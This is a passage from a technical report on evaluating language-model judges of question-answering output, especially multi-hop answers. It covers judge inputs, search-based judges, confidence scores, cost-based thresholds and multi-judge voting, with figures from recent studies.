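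Evidence from 2026 models is limited but consistent with these findings. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether two models could tell their own faulty programs from working ones. The faulty programs had passed an inadequate set of tests, so they weren't obviously broken. MiMo-v2.5-Pro had an AUC of 0.639 on its own programs and 0.786 on programs by others. The two sets contained different programming tasks, so the difference may not be due to authorship. Most of the faulty programs also had no working program for the same task, so the model may have been recognizing tasks with weak tests more than individual errors.

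A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Two models that learned the same false claim from the same web pages would both accept it, even if different companies trained them.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Recent models know far more than those of 2022 but still accept many wrong answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They collected 413,562 verdicts on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions in academic subjects, and 55,971 on MMMU-Pro, which also uses images. Most judges had high sensitivity on MMLU-Pro, but several accepted a substantial share of incorrect answers.

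Much of this did not show up in overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have done nearly as well. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 89% of the answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. This fits the pattern that weak models' errors are easier to detect, although the judge was also different.

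Questions with images were harder. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5's verdicts were 70.0% accurate and its sensitivity was 84.4%. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so its specificity must have been below 70%.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) come closer to the multi-hop setting in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, because their answers came from systems that searched for information. They asked 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as how many papers reported a certain result or the median efficiency of a type of device. They could calculate the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

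Three models then judged the answers from the question and answer alone. Accuracy among passed answers is calculated here from the published error rates.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Accuracy among passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.58 | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.13 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.20 | 26% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly useful. The answers it passed were three times as likely to be correct as the answers overall. Keeping only the answers that the Discriminator passed raised accuracy from 31.1% to just 39.7%. The two small models were little better than chance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an intermediate result, a balanced accuracy of 0.645 (a J of 0.29), for a judge with neither source material nor a reference answer.

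Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with the correct labels varied by type of question, and was no better than chance when a question asked for a comparison between two materials or a trend over several years. The answers to these questions summarize many papers, so the model is very unlikely to have known them from memory.

The most accurate of the six systems, which could query the database, got 52.6% of the questions right, but it was also the hardest to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's incorrect answers as correct, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched only text. All six systems used the same model to write their answers, so the difference came from how they found their information. A wrong database query still returns an exact figure, and the figure doesn't show that the query was wrong.

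The small judges had the opposite problem with the worst system, which answered from memory without searching and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B passed 67.9% of this system's errors, compared with 45.7% across all six systems, and ranked it best. The system also used Qwen3-14B, so the judge was checking answers against the same memory that produced them. Qwen3-8B passed even more of the errors, 91.3%, so using the same model can't fully explain the result. Related models may share false information, and small judges may accept confident answers on subjects on which they have little information.

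Whether a judge with a higher J is better depends on how accurate the question-answering system is. Claude Opus 5.5 caught far more incorrect answers than the Discriminator, but it also flagged 30.7% of the correct ones, compared with the Discriminator's 2.6%. About 92% of Claude Opus 5.5's flags were right on these answers because nearly four in five answers were wrong. If both judges' error rates stayed the same for a more accurate system, half of Claude Opus 5.5's flags would be wrong when the system was right 74% of the time, whereas the Discriminator would reach that point only at about 93%. For a system that was right 90% of the time, only about one in four of Claude Opus 5.5's flags would be right.

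## What the judge is shown: passages, reasoning steps and reference answers

A judge that is given only a question and an answer has to check the answer from memory. Developers can also give it the passages the system retrieved, the system's reasoning steps or, in a test, the reference answer. Each of these exposes different errors.

### A wrong first hop

Take the question "In which year was the singer of Radiohead born?" The singer is Thom Yorke, who was born in 1968. Suppose a system gets the first hop wrong:

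1. It searches for the band's singer. The passage it retrieves lists Thom Yorke as the singer and Jonny Greenwood as a guitarist, but the system misreads it and concludes that Greenwood is the singer.
2. It searches for Greenwood's date of birth and retrieves a passage that gives 5 November 1971.
3. It answers "1971".

| What the judge sees besides the question and answer | What it can find out |
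|---|---|
| Nothing | "1971" fits the question. The judge can flag it only if it remembers when Yorke was born. |
| Only the passage about Greenwood | 1971 is Greenwood's year of birth. The judge has to remember that Greenwood is not the singer. |
| Both passages | Yorke is the singer and 1971 is Greenwood's year of birth, so nothing supports the answer. |
| The reasoning steps | The system took Greenwood for the singer. A judge that knows the band can reject this claim. |
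| Both passages and the steps | The first step contradicts the first passage, so the error began there. |
| The reference answer, 1968 | The answer is wrong, but the judge can't tell why. |

Even with both passages, the judge can only find that the answer 1971 is unsupported. It can't prove the answer false, because neither passage gives Yorke's year of birth and the two men could have been born in the same year.

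The difference between unsupported and false matters when a faulty chain ends in a correct answer. If the question had asked for the singer's country of birth, the same mistake would have led to "England", which is right for both men. A judge shown the reference answer would pass it, but one shown the passages and steps might flag it. Zhou, Liu and Dou (2025), in *How Credible Is an Answer From Retrieval-Augmented LLMs?*, therefore score multi-hop answers separately for correctness and for groundedness (support from relevant sources). Sensitivity measures only correctness, so a judge that requires support will look too strict by that measure.

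### Passages

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured the value of each input by giving the same judge different material. Its test closest to multi-hop question answering used part of HaluEval, a benchmark of plausible false answers written by a language model. The questions in this part come from HotpotQA (*aiXamine*, 2025), and each item has a source passage, a question, a right answer and a false one (*CHORD*, 2026).

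Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both answers to 500 of these questions. The first two specificities below are calculated from the other published figures.

| What the judge saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Question and answer | 46% | 83% | 0.645 |
| Question, answer and source passage | 85% | 85% | 0.852 |
| Question, answer and reference answer | 96% | 88% | 0.919 |

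The source passage helped mainly by stopping the judge from rejecting correct answers. Without it, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers. The Hosho paper suggests that the question prompted the model to form its own belief about the answer and use it as a reference, which would explain this pattern. Removing the question improved the judge's verdicts, but the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

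It is odd that a judge could do so well from the answer alone, because an answer such as "1971" can't be checked without the question. The judge must have used clues in the answers themselves, such as a recognizably false statement or a difference in style between the dataset's right answers and the ones a language model made up. A real system writes its right and wrong answers in the same style, so they would contain fewer clues of that sort. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over exactly to a system such as ReAct+.

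A more capable model did not make up for missing source documents. The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

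HaluEval supplies the right passage, but a real system may retrieve the wrong one. The researchers simulated this on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which human annotators have marked the errors. They replaced each answer's source with the source for a different question. On answers that contained no errors, the judge made 7.5 false complaints per answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. The judge treated statements as unsupported because an unrelated passage did not mention them.

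Extra passages did much less harm. Hiding the true source among two to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by only two to five percentage points. Showing the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, reduced that share from 92.7% to 90.8% and raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 3.36 to 3.73. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for each complaint lowered the number of false complaints to 2.88.

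Selecting sentences this way could remove evidence the judge needs for multi-hop questions. The sentence closest to "1971" is about Greenwood's birth, but the sentence needed to spot the error names Yorke as the singer and contains no date. A developer who wants to shorten the judge's input should keep some evidence for every hop, not just the last one.

If the evidence for one hop is missing, the judge has to detect the gap, which many models do poorly. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law, each of which required two linked documents. For example, one document might set a limit based on a building's "floor area" and refer to another for the definition. When the researchers withheld the second document, the only correct choice was that the question could not be answered. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the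 time, Qwen3-32B 54.4% and HyperClovaX-14B 43.0%. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge with incomplete passages faces the same difficulty. If it fills the gap from memory, it may pass an answer that the passages don't support.

### Reasoning steps

Passages show whether an answer has support. To find out where a chain went wrong, the judge also needs the system's intermediate conclusions. *StepGap* checks each step against the evidence retrieved up to that point and gives a faulty step one of three labels. For the step "The singer of Radiohead is Jonny Greenwood", the label would depend on the passage:

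| Retrieved passage | Label |
|---|---|
| Thom Yorke is Radiohead's singer and Greenwood plays guitar. | Contradicted claim |
| "Radio Head" is a song by Talking Heads. | Irrelevant evidence |
| Greenwood is a member of Radiohead. | Missing bridge |

Each label points to a different repair: withdraw the claim, search again, or search for the missing link.

The checker works in up to five stages. In the first three, GPT-4.1-mini reads the step and its evidence:

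1. Check that the step is about the right person or thing and the right relation. A step that looks up the band's guitarist when the question asks for the singer fails here, as a contradicted claim.
2. If the step concludes that something can't be determined, check that the evidence really leaves it open.
3. Check that the passage is about the right subject, and copy out a sentence that bears on the claim.

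A small entailment model, which only decides whether one statement follows from another, does the rest:

4. Compare the copied sentence with the claim. If the claim follows, the step passes. If the sentence contradicts it, the label is contradicted claim, and if it does neither, the label is missing bridge.
5. If a final answer has no supporting sentence in its own passage, look through the passages from earlier steps. If none supports it, the label is irrelevant evidence.

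The entailment model receives only the sentence and the claim, so earlier remarks can't influence it. In one case, the question was how many passengers the airline in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, and the evidence gave a figure of 294,000 for the terminal. A version that used GPT-4.1-mini throughout rejected the correct answer because a terminal is not an airline, while the full checker accepted it. *StepGap* attributes the wrong rejection to wording from the first stage carrying over into the later check.

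In another case, the error appears only when the steps are combined. Asked whether the physicist Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and the actress Elfie Pertramer came from the same country, a system found that Kuhn was a "British physicist" and Pertramer a German actress, and answered no. Both findings had support, but Kuhn was born in Germany, and "British physicist" doesn't establish where he came from. The checker passed the individual findings and labelled the conclusion a missing bridge.

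*StepGap* reports an F1 score of 72.0 for its checker and 70.1 for the version that used only GPT-4.1-mini, on the 181 annotated steps from 82 questions. For this report, the counts below were reconstructed from the published precision and recall, and Youden's J was calculated from the shares of faulty steps flagged and sound steps passed. A checker that flags every step is included for comparison.

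| Checker | Faulty steps flagged, of 104 | Sound steps passed, of 77 | Step-level F1 | Question-level F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGap | 76 | 46 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini only | 74 | 44 | 70.1 | 81.8 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini only | 91 | 9 | 69.2 | 91.4 | −0.01 |
| Flags everything | 104 | 0 | 73.0 | 91.4 | 0 |

Question-level F1 counts a success whenever the final answer was wrong and the checker flagged at least one step, even if it was the wrong step. A checker that flags everything therefore catches every wrong answer, and its precision equals the share of answers that are wrong. If that share is w, the score is:

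F1 = 2w / (1 + w)

In this sample, 69 of the 82 answers were wrong, so w is 0.84 and the score is 91.4. The GPT-5-mini checker reached exactly this score by flagging about 88% of steps, although it could not tell faulty steps from sound ones. *StepGap* calls this a trap and recommends step-level F1 instead.

Step-level F1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. More than half of the steps were faulty, so flagging every step would score 73.0, which is higher than StepGap's 72.0. Youden's J avoids this problem because it is zero when every step is flagged. StepGap's J is slightly higher than that of the GPT-4.1-mini version, but StepGap caught only two more faulty steps and passed only two more sound ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

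*StepGap* acknowledges that the two F1 scores are statistically indistinguishable and defends its design on other grounds. Removing a component always made its checker worse, while three of four removals improved the GPT-4.1-mini version, which suggests that the components of that version were making errors that cancelled out. But those three improvements were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, equivalent to a few steps, and *StepGap* tested removing only two of its own five stages.

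Step labels are also hard to turn into a verdict on the whole answer, because false alarms accumulate if an answer is flagged whenever any of its steps is. StepGap passed about 60% of sound steps. If its errors were independent, it would pass a chain of two sound steps only 36% of the time. *StepGap* also gives counts by question, which match the scores of the GPT-4.1-mini version. At least one step had a flag in 56 of 69 wrong answers and 12 of 13 correct ones. Used to judge whole answers, that checker would flag 81% of wrong answers (its specificity) and pass 8% of correct ones (its sensitivity), which is worse than guessing. Some of the 12 flags were probably justified, since a system can reach a correct answer without evidence for it, and 13 correct answers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the labels look more useful for finding out what went wrong in an answer already under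 suspicion than for deciding which answers to flag.

In six of the checker's 13 misses that *StepGap* examines, the evidence was less specific than the question required, for example giving a year instead of a full date. False alarms often came from comparison questions, where the answer follows from two passages together but from neither alone.

*StepGap* also used the labels to reward models during training. The rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's exact match, averaged over three datasets, from 32.1% to 35.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.1% to 25.4%.

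### Reference answers

A judge with the reference answer only has to decide whether the answer it is judging agrees with the reference, so it doesn't need to know the subject or follow the reasoning. Having the reference can reverse the Discriminator's pattern of passing nearly all correct answers and missing most incorrect ones.

Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o answer real questions about fire-safety law and then grade its own answers against official ones from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers checked the grades. The judge passed 85.0% of the answers they considered correct and flagged 96.8% of those they considered incorrect.

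The judge was too strict because it treated the official answer as a complete standard. Many official answers were brief, and the judge marked down responses that gave more detail. The prompt also required answers to be "sufficiently comprehensive", so some responses failed for leaving something out even though everything in them was true.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) found a result in the same direction using GPT-5 mini as the judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge passed 897 of 980 correct answers (91.5%) and flagged 869 of 873 incorrect ones (99.5%). The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete.

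The true sensitivity may be lower. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers but discarded 147 that the judge had first flagged and then accepted when asked again without the reference. Many of those were probably correct answers that the judge had wrongly flagged. If all of them were, the judge initially accepted only 897 of 1,127 correct answers, a sensitivity of 79.6%.

| Judge with reference answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
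|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fire-safety law | 85.0% | 96.8% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini, TruthfulQA | 91.5% | 99.5% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HaluEval | 95.6% | 88.2% | 0.84 |

The HaluEval result is the opposite because the test's correct answers repeat the reference answers, which gives the judge almost no reason to reject them. A real system would word its correct answers differently, so sensitivity would probably fall.

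References help most when a question has a single right answer. A news article can have many acceptable summaries, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that showing the judge a reference summary made it worse at telling false sentences from true ones. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone and 0.618 when a correct reference summary was added, because it flagged true sentences that the reference omitted. Similarly, if the question is "Name a film by the director of *Tenet*" and the reference is *Inception*, a judge may wrongly reject *Dunkirk*.

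### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference-based judge is supposed to follow the reference even when the model itself would answer differently. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 models do this. They replaced the reference answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones, such as another person's name. They then had the models grade two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

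A judge that followed instructions would pass the answer that matched the replacement and flag the other, scoring 100%. A judge that relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference would do the opposite and score 0%. A judge that flagged any answer in conflict with either the reference or its own knowledge would flag both and score 50%.

The drop was largest on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same broad type:

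| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference they were given. Plausible replacements caused fewer errors than random ones. With those, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ.

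The drop in accuracy appears to occur because the reference conflicts with the judge's own answer, not because the judge misunderstands the task. Lee and colleagues also tested questions on which the judge's answer differed from the dataset's. When they used the judge's answer as the reference, the drop almost disappeared. Judges followed a replaced reference less often when the replacement was a famous person or when the question concerned a fact that never changes. They followed it more often on facts that change quickly, which is reassuring because their own knowledge of those facts is most likely to be out of date.

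Changing the prompt helped only in part. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although this did help with plausible replacements.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, and their comparisons within model families support this. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and switching on reasoning removed most of Qwen-3-30B's losses. The problem seems to be much smaller in newer models that reason before they answer.

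A judge is sometimes right to override a reference, as with the HotpotQA river question whose reference answer is "Buffalo". But the score then depends partly on the dataset's answers and partly on the judge's own, and a reader can't tell how much on each. It is safer to have the judge score against the reference and flag any disagreement separately, so that a person can check the disputed questions.

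### A judge that searches for its own evidence

Reference answers are available in tests but not in normal use. A judge's high accuracy with a reference shows that it can score a benchmark, but is little evidence of how well it would screen live answers. In live use, the judge has at most the system's passages and reasoning steps, which may contain the mistake it is meant to detect.

One alternative is to let the judge look for evidence itself. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, built a judge that works in rounds:

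1. The model writes a search query. The first query uses only the question, so that the proposed answer doesn't steer the search.
2. A web search engine returns up to three results.
3. The model summarizes the results.
4. It notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open, and what is still missing. The next query uses these notes.

After a fixed number of rounds, the model reads the whole record and gives a verdict and an explanation. On the Radiohead question, it might find Yorke's name in the first round and his year of birth in the second. It would then reject "1971" without seeing the system's mistaken first step.

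Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 300 HotpotQA questions. Three graduate researchers labelled the answers, and the majority label was final. The table shows agreement with the majority labels (Cohen's kappa) for GPT-4o-mini as the judge, alongside two methods that use the reference answer.

| Model that answered | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini with search | Exact match | GPT-4 with reference answer |
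|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Searching roughly doubled the judge's agreement with people. For two of the three answering models, the judge with search came close to GPT-4 given the reference answer and did better than exact match. Without search, it erred mainly by accepting incorrect answers. These models are old, and newer ones have more knowledge and search better, so both columns would probably be higher today.

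The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the searching judge. The human annotators saw the reference answers and labelled a response correct if it agreed with them. If the judge found good evidence that a reference was wrong, its verdict would have counted as an error.

The judge also made other kinds of errors. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases from HotpotQA and AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, in which the judge disagreed with the annotators. They attributed 23 to misunderstanding the question and 15 to incomplete evidence. A judge can make either error at many points in a multi-hop question. For example, a judge that mistakes Greenwood for the singer will search for Greenwood's date of birth, find 1971 and mark the answer correct, with a source that supports it.

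The method also takes a lot of computation. Each round requires a search and three model calls, and the verdict requires one more call, so three rounds take ten calls, compared with one for the Discriminator. The judge is in effect a second question-answering system, and searching a different collection makes it less likely to repeat the first system's mistakes.

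## Setting how strict the judge is: scores, votes and vetoes

A judge that answers only YES or NO has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, but different uses need different balances between the two. For example, a service that answers medical questions needs a stricter judge than a trivia game does. If the judge gives each answer a score instead, the developer can flag every answer below a threshold and set that threshold to suit the task.

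Changing the prompt can also make a judge stricter or more lenient, but the effect is hard to control. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the worked examples in the prompt of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which compared the same 200 answers to questions about videos with reference answers each time. Human annotators, with another model settling their disagreements, accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted about 55% when two of its four examples ended in "yes" and 86.0% when three did. It still accepted 58.0% when only one did, so mostly negative examples did not make it stricter. The 86.0% figure comes from a single set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

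### Four kinds of score

The cheapest score comes from the verdict itself. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn the probabilities of YES and NO into a score:

score = p(YES) / [p(YES) + p(NO)]

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. P(True) is a score of this kind.

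This score is much less useful when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, as the Discriminator does. Once the judge has written in its THOUGHT that an answer doesn't fit, the JUDGMENT is almost certain to be NO, however close the decision was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem in a judge that wrote its reasoning first. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge writes structured output, and that three Qwen3.5 models tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in right ones.

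Some models also give nearly all-or-nothing scores. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recovered the probability of the losing verdict in 153 judgments and found a median of one in ten billion. It recommends using the log-odds, log p(YES) − log p(NO), to separate scores that would otherwise all round to 1, but it set no threshold for its own Gemma and Llama judges and used whichever verdict was more likely.

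A developer can instead run the judge several times with some randomness and use the share of YES verdicts as the score. This suits judges that reason before giving a verdict, because each run writes a new THOUGHT. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one and allow only 11 different scores. The share measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts every time gets a perfect score.

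Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number is simpler, but models tend to repeat a few values. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a judge score 10,705 answers this way, and the judge used only 13 different values.

A fourth kind of score comes from a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The developer trains the classifier on answers labelled as correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues tested one on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using the activations of Qwen3.5-9B as it answered. Its AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, was 0.839 when the model answered from memory and 0.932 when it had the supporting passages. The best methods that compared ten extra answers per question reached 0.805 and 0.861 in the same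 two settings. The classifier needs the model's activations, which companies selling closed models rarely provide.

Alves and Vermeersch compared several scores on the same answers. The last column shows how many answers a system could accept if 95% of the accepted ones had to be correct.

| Score | AUC | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.88 | 62.1% |
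| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Judge's stated score | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, so a larger judge would probably do better. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the model only has to find the answer in a passage.

The judge's scores were nevertheless better calibrated than the classifier's (an average calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.22). About 81% of the answers were correct, and the judge's scores clustered near that figure. A judge that gave every answer a score of 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Rescaling fixed the classifier's calibration, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

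### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and a judge scores each one from 0 to 1. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The last two columns total the judge's mistakes, counting each false flag (a correct answer flagged) as one, and each missed error as one in the first column and three in the second.

| Flag scores below | Correct answers flagged | Incorrect answers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost, miss = 1 | Cost, miss = 3 |
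|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 120 | 98% | 40% | 194 | 554 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 180 | 94% | 60% | **162** | 402 |
| 0.6 | 105 | 225 | 85% | 75% | 180 | **330** |
| 0.8 | 280 | 270 | 60% | 90% | 310 | 370 |
| Flag everything | 700 | 300 | 0% | 100% | 700 | 700 |

The judge's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against specificity at each threshold. Making the threshold stricter raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, which moves the judge along the same curve, while a better judge has a higher curve.

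If both errors are equally bad, the best of these thresholds is 0.4. If a missed error is three times as bad, it is 0.6. The same choice can be made one answer at a time. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, F the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a missed error. Flagging has an expected cost of pF, and passing has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, so flagging is cheaper when:

p < M / (M + F)

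The cutoff is 50% when missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct answer, and 75% when it is three times as bad. In the example, 63 of the 108 answers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 are correct, or 58%. The rule therefore passes them at the 50% cutoff and flags them at the 75% cutoff, which matches the table.

Picking the threshold with the highest Youden's J, here 0.6 (J = 0.60), still assumes a particular ratio between the harm of a missed error (M) and the harm of a false flag (F). It minimizes the total harm only if M/F equals a/(1 − a), where a is the base accuracy. With 70% of answers correct, that means treating a missed error as 2.3 times as bad as a false flag. At a base accuracy of 95%, it would mean 19 times as bad.

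As the system gets more accurate, flags become less reliable, so the developer has to reset the threshold. If the system got 950 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's curve stayed the same, keeping the threshold at 0.4 would result in 77 mistakes, counting missed wrong answers and flagged right answers equally. Flagging nothing would result in 50.

Sometimes the threshold depends on staff time instead. If people can review only 5% of answers, they should read the lowest-scoring 5%, and the best score is the one that puts the most errors there. AUC may not identify that score, because it reflects the share of errors caught averaged over every possible review budget, as Gulati and Wunder prove. They compared a judge's YES probability with a classifier on the judge's activations, using mathematics problems and three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. At a 5% budget, the classifier caught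 more of the errors in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. In one of those tests it caught 9.3 points more, even though the difference in AUC could have been due to chance.

### Checking the threshold on new answers

Classifiers on activations need checking on each new kind of question. Gulati and Wunder's classifiers had a lower AUC when trained on one set of problems and tested on another. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers Alves and Vermeersch's classifier accepted were correct on the original datasets, but only 88% were correct on six new ones. When they chose a new threshold to restore 95% accuracy, the share of answers the classifier could accept fell from 62.1% to 20.7%.

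The labels used to choose a threshold also matter. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used questions from three datasets, including HotpotQA, to choose rules for rescaling a model's stated confidence. Exact match had marked 42% of the correct answers as wrong, so the selection favoured rules that gave those answers low confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the original confidence did and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. The sample had 141 answers, and on new questions the chosen rules' overall disadvantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

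### A model of leniency

In 2024, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed a simple way to separate a judge's skill from its tendency to say "correct". Their judges compared answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers. The model assumes that a judge applies the criteria properly with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P₊ whether or not the answer is right. This gives:

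sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Adding the two equations shows that P_c equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is Youden's J. The second equation then gives P₊ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − P_c). A P₊ above 0.5 means the judge is biased towards passing answers. The sensitivities and specificities below are calculated from the published values.

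| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | Over 99% | 66% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 92% | 46% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B had the same P_c but different P₊ values. Only JudgeLM-7B had a P₊ below 0.5. Its value of 0.19 is probably a mistake, because it implies that the judge passed about 54% of the answers. According to the published scores, it passed about 75%, more than the human annotators did.

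Real judges miss some kinds of wrong answer more than others, so a model that assumes they guess at random when they fail fits them poorly. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the wrong answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. The random-guessing model fits the Discriminator even worse. It would give the Discriminator a P_c of 0.31 and a P₊ of 0.96, which describe a judge that mostly guesses and nearly always guesses "correct". The Discriminator was actually doing a narrower task well.

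### Fourteen judges and a veto

A developer with several judges can score an answer by how many of them flag it. A majority vote is one possible threshold, and a veto by a minority is a stricter one. *Beyond Consensus* compared the two thresholds in a study of feedback on students' programs, so its error rates don't apply to multi-hop question answering.

Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and each then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges had a specificity below 25%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 53.5%, with a sensitivity of 83.8%.

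Majority voting had a specificity of only 19.2%, because most of the judges usually missed the same invalid feedback. A veto rule, which rejected feedback whenever at least four judges objected, raised specificity to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number, so a developer would have to label a sample for a new task. The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, and the majority rule counted a missing vote as a vote against the feedback.

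Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher J than the four-vote veto (0.37 compared with 0.26), but it would be the better choice only if missing an invalid piece of feedback were more than about six times as bad as flagging a valid one. For every 1,000 pieces of feedback, the veto would flag about 42 valid and 23 invalid ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 150 valid and 40 invalid ones, or 108 more false flags and 17 more correct ones.

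Lowering the veto threshold to a single vote would still have missed some invalid feedback, because 26% of it (29% according to a figure caption) got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, only 1.8% would have got past all of them. Even if each had caught only 15%, the share would have been 10%.

### Flagging an answer if either judge objects

With two judges, the strictest rule flags an answer if either one does. If s₁ and s₂ are their sensitivities and t₁ and t₂ their specificities, a correct answer passes only when both judges pass it, and an incorrect answer gets through only when both miss it. If the judges make their errors independently:

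combined sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

Two independent judges with the Discriminator's rates would together have a sensitivity of 0.974², or 94.9%, and a specificity of 1 − 0.668², or 55.4%. J would rise from 0.31 to 0.50, but two off-topic checks could not achieve this improvement.

A specificity of 55.4% means flagging 190 of the 343 incorrect answers in Gao and colleagues' sample. The Discriminator flagged 114, so the other judge would have to flag 76 of the 229 that the Discriminator passed. Only 17 of those 229 were off-topic, so a perfect off-topic check would bring the total to 131, or 38.2%.

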